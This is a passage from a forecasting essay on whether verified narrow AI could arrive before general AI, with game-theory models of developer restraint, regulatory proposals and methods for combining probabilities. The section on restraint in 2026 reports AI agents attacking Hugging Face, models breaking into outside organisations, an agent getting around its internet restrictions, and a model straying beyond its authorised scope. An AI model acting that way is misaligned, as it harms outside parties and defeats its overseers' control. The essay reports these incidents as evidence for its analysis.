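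The other reading is that general models are making verification easy enough for narrow-first deployment. Dalrymple now describes keeping a powerful, untrusted model in a secure container, where it writes software or trains small neural networks that each do one job. People take a product out only after the model has proved that the product meets its specification. The large model comes first, but the systems in public use are narrow and verified. Ammann points to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, work that might have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This is good evidence that general models can write software on the necessary scale, but not that they can prove it correct. They still do much worse on proofs for whole projects than on short exercises.

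The second reading better fits the reasons ARIA gave, since ARIA put the money into verification tools and did not leave the field. But it is still a forecast, because no verified product of the programme is yet in wide use. It also allows very little time if general AI comes early. The earliest median above, August 2028, is about eight months after the end of 2027. That is half the 16 months that researchers on the HACMS programme needed to replace one quadcopter's software. AI could shorten such work considerably, and general AI in the sense used here would probably come later than the weak version that Metaculus forecasters expect in 2028. If it came in October 2032, there would be nearly five years, which might be enough to spread verified firewalls and other security software widely. Verified grid controllers would be harder to deploy in that time, because their engineers also need a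 sound model of the grid, physical trials and a regulator's approval.

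## Whether developers would hold general AI back

If general AI is likely to arrive before verified systems are in wide use, the pathway can succeed only if the developers who could build general AI wait. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, and it can't be sure that any of them will wait too. ARIA's founding thesis includes a small mathematical model of this choice. The model leaves out a great deal, but its inputs are explicit, so anyone can change them and see how the result changes.

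### Two developers and one choice

Dalrymple imagines two players, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses either safe development, which uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, or mainstream development, which has no such restriction. One player then wins the race to build advanced AI, and the winner's system may cause an accident that leaves both players with nothing.

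An accident scores 0, and winning with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1. The other inputs are as follows:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident with a mainstream design | 50% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| Chance that each player wins if both choose the same way | 50% |
| Share of the value that the loser keeps if a mainstream player wins | 10% |
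| Share of the value that the loser keeps if a safe player wins | At least 99% |
| Yearly discount rate | 5.33% |
| Restricted period, T | 10 years |
| Share of mainstream AI's value that safe AI earns during that period | 16.9% |

The loser does so well against a safe winner because Dalrymple expects a safe programme to share its benefits internationally. The discount rate measures impatience. It is 5.33%, the US central bank's interest rate when he wrote, so £1 next year is worth about 95p today.

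Safe development costs the players money only during the restricted period, after which they can use AI freely. To find how much value they retain overall, Dalrymple uses

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where α₀ is the share earned during the period and γ is 1/1.0533. Over ten years γᵀ is 0.595, so the years after the restricted period account for 59.5% of all discounted value and the restricted years for the other 40.5%. The players get 16.9% of the earlier value and all of the later value, which comes to 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%.

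The four possible payoffs follow from this:

- If both players are safe, each has an equal chance of keeping 100% or 99% of the retained value, and there is a 0.6% risk of an accident. The payoff is 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663 = 0.66.
- A player who is safe alone wins 5% of the time. Otherwise the mainstream rival wins, half of those wins end in an accident, and the safe player keeps 10% of the value in the rest. The payoff is 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08.
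- A player who is mainstream alone wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases. The other 5% of the time, it shares in the safe rival's success. The payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 = 0.51.
- If both are mainstream, each wins half the time and half of all outcomes are accidents. The payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275, or 0.28 after rounding.

| Payoff to a player who chooses | Rival is safe | Rival is mainstream |
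|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by being safe if the rival is safe (0.66 against 0.51), and by being mainstream if the rival is mainstream (0.28 against 0.08). "All safe" and "all mainstream" are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each may settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will turn up.

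Both players prefer "all safe", but each needs assurance that the other will develop safely. A player should choose safe development only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. The threshold is above 50% because a player loses more from being safe alone than it gains from both being safe. Two developers who both want to cooperate will therefore race if each thinks the other is 50% likely to cooperate.

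### Changing the inputs

"All safe" is stable only while the players retain at least about 50.5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Changing the inputs can easily lower the retained value below that threshold or raise the threshold.

| Inputs changed | Both safe | Mainstream against a safe rival | Both mainstream | Is "all safe" stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 13 years, 6% of value | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Yes |
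| 15 years, 5% of value | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | No |
| 30 years, 3% of value | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | No |
| 10% discount rate | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | No |
| 20% accident risk for mainstream AI | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.44 | No |

The row with 30 years and 3% gives Dalrymple's estimate of how people saw safe development in 2024. With those inputs, the players are in a deadlock, in which both would rather race than wait together. He hoped a successful programme would change that perception to 13 years and 6%, which is just enough to make cooperation stable. The programme was partly an attempt to change what developers believed about safe AI, so it could in principle have worked before anyone deployed safe AI.

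The other three unstable rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Both players would be better off if both were safe, but each does better by going mainstream whatever the other does, so trust alone is not enough to make them cooperate. The row with 15 years and 5% uses the two limits in Dalrymple's account of how the plan might change the world, and cooperation fails there. At a 5% share, "all safe" stops being stable when the wait reaches about 14 years. The share would have to be nearly 9% for it to remain stable with a 15-year wait.

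Time matters more than interim profit here. Players who earned nothing during the restricted period could still wait about 13 years. Earning 5% adds only one year to that limit, and earning 16.9% raises it to about 17 years.

The discount rate is a weak point because companies often expect a higher return than a central bank pays. With a ten-year wait, cooperation fails if the rate exceeds about 9.5%. A government might accept 5.33% or less, which suggests that states could keep such an agreement more easily than companies.

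The model depends most heavily on the accident risk of mainstream AI. If that risk is below roughly 34%, a developer whose rival chooses safe AI does better by going mainstream than by choosing safe AI too, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Dalrymple's 50% is well above that, but he didn't estimate it from evidence. He used a mathematical rule for choosing a probability when one has minimal confidence, which gives 50% for each outcome when there are only two. Many AI developers would probably choose a lower figure.

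More patient players would cooperate at a much lower accident risk. At a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple calls a "distant future" rate, the threshold drops to about 9%. Whether developers race or cooperate might therefore depend on how much they care about the 2040s.

By contrast, cooperation doesn't require the safe design to be nearly as safe as he assumes. With his other inputs, "all safe" would still be stable if the design's accident risk were as high as 24%. Imperfect verification therefore wouldn't by itself ruin the incentive to cooperate, although that doesn't make a 24% risk acceptable. A long wait, or a rival who thinks mainstream AI is fairly safe, would be a bigger threat to cooperation.

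### What the model leaves out

Dalrymple calls this the simplest possible framework, and some of its simplifications favour cooperation, such as the assumption that both players agree about the risk. If they disagree, one optimist can be enough to make both race. For example, if one developer puts the accident risk of mainstream AI at 50% and the other at 10%, the optimist expects a payoff of 0.89 from going mainstream against a safe rival and 0.66 from being safe, so it races. The pessimist anticipates this and expects only 0.08 from being safe alone and 0.28 from racing, so it races too, although it believes the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

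There are also more than two developers. Suppose six companies could build general AI, and a single one that goes mainstream harms the others' prospects as much as the rival does in the two-player game. Each company then needs to be 57% sure that all five others will hold back. If their decisions are independent, each of the five must be about 89% likely to hold back. In practice the decisions would be linked, since companies watch each other closely, and this could make restraint more or less likely.

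The model also leaves out cheating, because each player makes one choice and keeps to it. With Dalrymple's inputs, a player has no reason to cheat, because secretly going mainstream against a safe rival has a payoff of 0.51, which is less than the payoff from cooperation. But a rival who can't inspect the player's data centres doesn't know which inputs the player believes in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by cheating, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties as well as trust.

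The model also assumes a fixed wait of ten years. If research stayed on schedule, the incentive to cooperate would grow each year as the end came closer. But if delays kept adding another ten years, as sometimes happens in research, players might give up long before any guarantee was ready.

The model doesn't account for a developer with a big lead, who might be able to slow down and still finish first. In the model, a lone safe player has only a 5% chance of winning. If that chance rose above about 37%, safe development would be the better choice even against a mainstream rival, and "all mainstream" would stop being stable.

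### Aguirre's plan

Laws could change these payoffs. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Aguirre proposes to block superintelligence with limits on computing power and to discourage AGI with liability. He would cap the total computation that goes into any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He chose computing power because advanced chips are scarce, expensive and easy to count, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing.

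Chips could help with enforcement. Aguirre describes hardware that reports its location, connects only to approved chips, or stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. The hardware could also produce a cryptographic record of how much computation went into training a model. In the stag hunt, this record would help by letting a developer check whether its rival is holding back.

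Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example of how the caps might come into force. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the limit and urge other countries to do the same. It might lift the pause if those countries refused. A treaty and an international agency would follow, with restrictions on advanced chips for countries that stayed out. The option to lift the pause protects the United States from holding back alone for long, but it also gives rivals some reason to doubt that the pause will last.

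Below the caps, developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre exempts systems that lack one of the three properties, systems that use far less computing power than the caps allow, and systems with a guarantee of safety. Exempt developers would face only ordinary liability, under which a victim usually has to show fault.

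Narrow systems therefore get an explicit exemption. Aguirre defines them as having "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which developers specifically designed and trained them. A general model restricted to controlling a power grid wouldn't qualify, because it wasn't trained specifically for that task. It might qualify under the exemption for guaranteed safety if an agency or an accredited auditor approved the evidence.

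He also sorts systems into tiers:

| System is strong in | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three properties | A simple voice assistant | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold, for capability | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | A driverless car that drives as well as an expert | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
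| All three | AGI | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controls such as a kill switch |
| Above either computing cap | Superintelligence | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

Because "strong" capability means matching human experts, a driverless car that drives as well as an expert would face stricter rules than one that drives worse, even though the worse car is more likely to hit someone. The tiers therefore favor the worse car, but a regulator could correct this through the safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

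The counting rules create a bigger problem for Safeguarded AI. Under Aguirre's definitions, a fine-tuned model's total includes all the computation that went into the original, and a small model trained on a larger one's output inherits the larger one's total. A grid controller derived from a frontier model above the cap would be illegal, no matter how narrow it was or how good its proof was. These rules close a loophole, but they favour systems with narrow training over general models that developers have restricted. Aguirre would, though, allow the international agency to raise the cap once developers can provide provable guarantees.

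He accepts that the caps would need adjusting, because cheaper hardware would let more small clusters reach the limit and better algorithms could achieve the same capability with less computation. He also writes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. In the game, a guaranteed loss worth about a fifth of winning the race would make safe development the better choice whatever the rival did. But developers would owe damages only after harm occurred, and a sufficiently bad accident might leave no court to enforce them.

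### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, wants outright prohibitions. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (the title doesn't refer to narrow AI), has three phases. Countries would first pass laws intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and secret development, and only after that develop the science of transformative AI under human control.

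By Dalrymple's numbers, a voluntary 20-year wait would be stable only if permitted AI earned at least 23% of the value of unconstrained AI. That might be achievable, since ControlAI would leave a great deal of AI legal. The wait would also be much easier to sustain with enforcement.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes national measures that include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and advanced systems would need licences. Because these rules target dangerous capabilities, even a narrow program that only breaks into computers would be illegal.

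Most narrow systems would benefit indirectly. The developer of a protein-structure predictor can easily show that it won't hack anything, because its only output is a list of atomic positions. Nobody knows how to show the same for a general model that writes software. If regulators applied the requirement literally, it could give developers a strong incentive to build narrow systems. It might also rule out the general models that Safeguarded AI needs to write its proofs, particularly if those models were good enough to automate AI research.

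Any exemption for narrow systems requires a legal test that companies can't easily game. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) write in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers must work out where the past decade's AI rules still apply and where general-purpose AI needs new ones. A company that sold a general model with a medical interface would prefer the older rules. Aguirre's definition would exclude the product from the exemption because of how the model was trained, while a law based only on the product's advertised use might exempt it.

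Neither plan would strictly enforce a narrow-first order. ControlAI's ban covers superintelligence and its precursors, and Aguirre would permit AGI below the caps if its developer could guarantee bounded risk. General AI as this forecast defines it falls well short of superintelligence and could be legal under both. Both plans also depend on China and the United States agreeing and being able to check each other's compliance.

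### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models. The policy had included a pledge to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Much the same policy follows from Dalrymple's model, in which pausing alone benefits a player only if it has a good chance of winning anyway.

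The summer's security incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into outside organisations during tests, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

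OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused other tool-use training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

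These decisions cost money and delayed products, so they are evidence that leading developers will stop when their own systems misbehave. They are much weaker evidence that developers would show the restraint a narrow-first pathway might need. The completed pauses lasted weeks, while Dalrymple's game concerns a decade. Each company was also responding to its own incidents, which threatened its customers and reputation. It would be harder to hold back a model that works well in order to reduce a risk that everyone shares.

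On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match that commitment and that Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, posted "Dario is right".

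Developers say they would like to slow down together, but each does alone only what requires little sacrifice, as players in a stag hunt might be expected to do. The evaluators may still matter more than they seem to, because outsiders inside a company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping a promise. Not all developers agreed, however. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), although Meta had delayed a model of its own. And Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

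Governments did less than the essay asked for. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those measures limits what a company may train. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

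The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Reuters' report on the summit, the next exchange was due by November. Talks could eventually provide some of the assurance that the game requires. An incident channel is a sensible start for two rivals with no previous arrangement of this kind, but it provides much less assurance than inspecting each other's data centres would.

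ARIA had already become more pessimistic by May. Ammann said then that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was looking less likely, and gave this as a reason to focus on making society more resilient, which doesn't require rivals to agree. The events of the following autumn made coordination look somewhat more likely, but none of them concerned gatekeepers.

### Slowing general AI or choosing narrow AI

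Almost all the restraint proposed or shown in 2026 was about pace. A plan published in July by the group behind *AI 2027* would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. Under such a plan, developers would still build superintelligence, only later. Choosing narrow AI instead would mean moving money, computing power and researchers from general models to specialised ones.

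A slower pace makes narrow systems more likely to come first only if they keep advancing. In the earlier race model, an agreement that doubled the wait for general AI and affected nothing else would raise the chance that narrow systems come first from 37.5% to about 55%. But a pause in frontier training also delays the models that would write the proofs. If it doubled both waits, the chance would stay at 37.5%. Society would have longer to use the narrow systems when they did come first, but the chance of a lead of at least three years would rise only from 27% to 32%.

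Governments could avoid some of this loss by letting developers keep using existing models for verification while limiting new ones. A cap on training might do this, because it leaves models below the limit in service. OpenAI's September pause was closer to the opposite, because it restricted the use of tools, which a model needs to run a proof checker.

Funders can also support narrow AI without slowing general AI. ARIA, for example, pays for verified security software while general models continue to advance. This avoids the assurance problem, but it leaves to chance whether narrow AI arrives first.

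### What people say they want

The best-known expert support for a deliberate narrow path comes from the Foresight Institute's Tool AI project. Nearly every interviewee preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term, but a random sample of AI researchers might well be less enthusiastic. The 13 people the project lists as interview or feedback participants had all agreed to help with a scenario about Tool AI, and one of them, Aguirre, has written a plan to prevent AGI. Only three were listed under Google, DeepMind or Anthropic, and none under OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

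In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of 39 votes favoured banning AI agents, and the reader who ran the poll found little support for the idea on the forum LessWrong either. The voters chose whether to answer, and even if they had been a random sample of forum users, the true share in favour could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%.

The two results also don't contradict each other, because the poll question implied a permanent ban. Someone can prefer tools for the next ten years without wanting to outlaw agents forever, or without supporting any particular law.

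Better polling would help governments judge whether voters would accept a delay. It would be less useful for predicting what developers will do, because both players in the stag hunt may race even though they prefer "all safe".

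## Combining the assumptions into one probability

The pathway's five assumptions concern useful work, verification, safe combination, time and restraint. Because these assumptions affect one another, giving each a separate probability and multiplying the five numbers produces the wrong forecast. All the inputs below illustrate how the calculation works and are not estimates from evidence.

### From five assumptions to one number

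In 600 of 1,000 imagined futures, narrow systems do enough of the valuable work. In half of those, people can also verify the needed properties, which leaves 300. In half of those 300, the verified parts also combine safely and help with later general AI, which leaves 150. The combined probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Each number is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.5 for verification, for example, applies only to futures in which narrow systems do enough of the work. Verification will be easier if that work is mainly running grids and vehicles than if it is mainly giving medical advice.

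Restraint is a way of gaining time, so it belongs inside the estimate for time. Suppose developers hold back in 20% of futures, and the chance of enough time is 0.8 if they do and 0.15 if they don't. The overall chance of enough time is then

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.28

and the pathway's probability is 0.15 × 0.28, or 4.2%. That is 42 of the 1,000 futures.

The 15% probability for time without restraint is well below the earlier race model's 37.5%. But the same model gives about 12% if general AI arrives twice as fast while the narrow systems' pace stays the same, and if the narrow systems need a lead of at least three years.

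A forecaster who multiplies restraint in as a fifth independent condition gets 0.15 × 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.8%, which is five times too low. That calculation leaves out the 18 futures in which the narrow systems arrive in time although nobody holds back. It also uses 0.28 as the chance of enough time, but that chance is 0.8 when developers hold back. Even if restraint were necessary, the answer would be 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 2.4%.

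### Assumptions that pull against each other

Faster AI progress makes proofs easier to find but leaves less time to use them. Both effects contributed to ARIA's change of course in 2025. A plateau gives engineers more time but weaker tools.

The next table divides the futures by the speed of AI progress. It keeps the average for verification at 0.5 and the average for time at 0.28, and the other two inputs at 0.6 and 0.5.

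| AI progress | Probability | Properties can be verified | There is enough time | Chance of the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.4% |
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 3.3% |
| Plateau | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 7.2% |
| Average | – | 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.3% |

The probability falls from 4.2% to 3.3% because verification is most likely to succeed in the futures with the least time. A forecaster can get the same result without the table by using the probability of enough time given that verification works, which is 0.22 with these inputs, instead of the unconditional 0.28. The plateau accounts for a fifth of all futures but 43% of the successful ones, so anyone who thinks a plateau is very unlikely should also lower their forecast for the pathway.

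Other links between the assumptions raise the pathway's probability. Narrow systems are more likely to do enough of the work in a plateau, where they have no general AI to compete with. If that chance were 0.9 in a plateau and 0.525 otherwise, the average would still be 0.6, but the pathway's probability would rise from 3.3% to 3.8%. Developers may also be more willing to wait if narrow systems are earning a lot, as they are in Dalrymple's game. Using a 30% chance of restraint instead of 20% in the original calculation gives a pathway probability of 5.2%.

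Work on verification could also shorten the time available for it, since verification tools can help train general models. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies are eager for new, challenging training tasks, and that verifying a firewall could be one.

### Which inputs move the answer most

Changing one input of the original calculation by 0.1 at a time gives these results:

| Input | Value | If 0.1 lower | If 0.1 higher |
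|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems do enough | 0.6 | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Properties can be verified | 0.5 | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Parts combine safely | 0.5 | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Developers hold back | 0.2 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Enough time, with restraint | 0.8 | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Enough time, without restraint | 0.15 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The combined probability depends most on the chance of enough time without restraint, because that chance applies to 80% of futures. It is also one of the inputs forecasters disagree about most. In the race model, this chance is 17% if the median wait for general AI is two years and 71% if it is 24 years. Using these values instead of 15% gives a combined probability of 4.4% and 10.9%, respectively.

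The inputs rank differently when each is changed by the same proportion. Halving any of the first three halves the combined probability, while halving the chance of restraint lowers it only to 3.2%. The probability of verification could easily fall by more than half, since a forecaster who accepts only proofs might set it at 0.1, while one who also accepts a taxi company's operating records would set it at 0.5.

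Small errors in the inputs also compound. If all six inputs are 0.1 too high, the true probability is 0.9%, and if all are 0.1 too low, it is 11%. Nobody can estimate any of these inputs to within 0.1, so the decimal in "4.2%" is useful only for checking the arithmetic.

### Why a detailed scenario seems too likely

Someone who has just read a good story about the pathway may find 4% absurdly low. The conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman studied, could cause this reaction. People who commit it judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible because every future that contains both events also contains each one.

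In April 1982, a group of 245 students made forecasts about the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and their geometric mean was 3.1%.

Experts made the same mistake at a forecasting congress that July, where 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group put the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group put the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination seem over three times as likely as the break alone, even though it was less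 probable.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of the probability that both happen. A scenario for the narrow-first pathway might describe a verified firewall that stops a famous attack, after which insurers start to demand proofs and regulators follow. Each event makes the next more believable, even though adding it makes the whole story less probable. Stories also make a plan seem more likely to succeed when each of its steps is likely. Such a plan may be just as likely to fail, but its failure is harder to imagine because it could happen in many different ways that are each improbable.

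Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to provoke this error, so the results don't show how common it is. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. They reduced the error rate to 25% by asking for the number of men out of 100 instead, and to 11% by also asking how many were over 55. Counting futures out of 1,000 and estimating each assumption before combining them uses both remedies.

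### The 2023 workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to assign probabilities to AI scenarios at a two-day workshop in 2023. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from an enforced pause to human extinction, and worked with specialists to find developments that would make each one more likely. About 20 forecasters and specialists then estimated the chances of those developments. The published results include no probability for any complete scenario.

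This method can show when a story is too detailed to be likely. In the participants' version of the pause, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads China and other countries to join a treaty banning training runs above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. But the participants gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign, by 2030, a treaty requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. If a ban would also need such transparency, the story is at most 16% likely, and including the blackmail lowers that limit further.

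Many of the workshop's questions were conditional. Participants considered AI agents that might repeatedly improve the software around their own language models, and a policy that would stop the agents from calling those models. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the policy and 67% with it. But they gave the policy itself only a 7% chance by 2027, so the overall chance of self-improvement was

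0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.88

The policy would make a substantial difference if it happened, but the possibility that it will happen barely changes the forecast. Restraint enters the pathway calculation in the same way but has a larger effect, because it is more likely and would raise the chance of having enough time from 0.15 to 0.8.

The participants also gave a 5% chance to a government adopting this policy together with limits on releasing powerful language models. If the policy had a 7% chance overall, this implies that the limits were about 71% likely if the policy was adopted. Multiplying the policies' separate probabilities could therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of the chance of both.

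On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The workshop is more useful as an example of how to ask such questions than as a source of inputs for 2026.

### Why a long chain gives too low an answer

Breaking a forecast into steps helps prevent a persuasive story from making the estimate too high, but it can also make the estimate too low. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a post by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

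Yudkowsky lists three causes of such errors:

- Forecasters don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than they thought.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so that some of the stages aren't really necessary.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the answer.

The last of these can cause large errors. Ten steps that are each 95% likely have a 60% chance of all succeeding, but a cautious forecaster who gives each 80% gets only 11%. In the pathway calculation, a forecaster might divide verification into a sound world model, a good specification and a working verifier. Giving each a reasonable-sounding 0.6 would lower the probability of verification from 0.5 to 0.22, and that of the whole pathway from 4.2% to 1.8%, without any new evidence.

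*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities, one of the longest published chains, to estimate the chance of general AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The factors include 60% for inventing the algorithms, 16% for running them at under $25 an hour, and 70% for avoiding derailment by war. The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that their steps are broad enough to allow for different routes and that they adjusted each probability for the earlier steps. For example, they raised the risks of war and regulation because they assumed that general AI was on its way.

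These checks are sensible, but being slightly too cautious at each of the ten steps can still make the final probability far too low. Halving the doubt at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the result from 0.4% to 12%, a factor of 30.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, handles the problem more cautiously. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. With low and high inputs, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. He tried shorter versions of the argument in case the number of premises was distorting the result, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit every premise. He also noted that a short argument can hide necessary steps, so fewer premises aren't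 automatically better.

Adding alternative routes can also make the combined probability too high. A forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, warns of this error, which is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky described. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. Rating each at 5%, which still sounds modest, raises that to about 40%.

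Multiplying probabilities is not in itself a fallacy. Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages, but a commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters did so all the time. Yudkowsky's worst example was an analysis by Jeff Kaufman of whether people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, reads Yudkowsky's post as describing a way to get such a model wrong, which is fairer than reading it as saying that all such models are wrong. A reasonable precaution for the pathway is to reconsider the probability of each later assumption, supposing that the earlier ones hold. For instance, if people had learned to verify complicated machines, they might also be better at checking how those machines interact. Raising the probability of safe combination from 0.5 to 0.7 for this reason gives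 a combined probability of 5.9%.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

The 4.2% estimate is not for a specific kind of narrow system, but a real forecast should be. The table compares systems that are narrow in training with general models that are narrow only in deployment, where their output or authority is limited. Its inputs are also illustrative.

| Input | Narrow in training | Narrow only in deployment |
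|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems do enough | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Properties can be verified | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Parts combine safely | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Developers hold back | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Enough time, with restraint | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Enough time, without restraint | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Chance of the pathway** | **1.0%** | **5.8%** |

Narrowly trained systems do less of the valuable work because they handle mixed jobs and ordinary language poorly. In the strict version used here, verifying them is also harder and slower because engineers can't rely on general models to write the proofs. Restricted general models do better in both respects but worse on safe combination, because they could pool their restricted abilities.

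Safeguarded AI falls between the two columns when its product is a small specialised controller, because general models write the proof. The probability is 2.5% if useful work is given 0.3, safe combination is given 0.6, and the other assumptions keep their original figures.

Under either definition, a forecaster who believes GPT-6 Astra is already general AI should enter zero for time, which makes the other inputs irrelevant.

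## Milestones that would confirm or refute the pathway

An estimate of about 4% for the pathway depends on guesses, but forecasters can correct it as events happen or fail to happen. They are more likely to do this honestly if they choose the events in advance and write down how much each one would change their estimate. Otherwise, almost any AI news can seem to support what they already believed.

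### Three tests of a good milestone

A good milestone is much more likely if the pathway is under way than if it isn't. An increase in papers on formal verification fails this test because it would probably happen either way. Questions with nearly certain answers fail it too. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030, so anyone who agrees with them would learn almost nothing from seeing it happen.

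Strangers should also be able to agree on whether a milestone happened, which is easier when it is defined by a number. The list *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), for example, suggests forecasting the year in which manufacturers will have sold 10,000 cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Other facts, such as the amount of computation in the largest training run, have no clear public source. For these, the list proposes a "resolution council" whose best estimate would settle the question.

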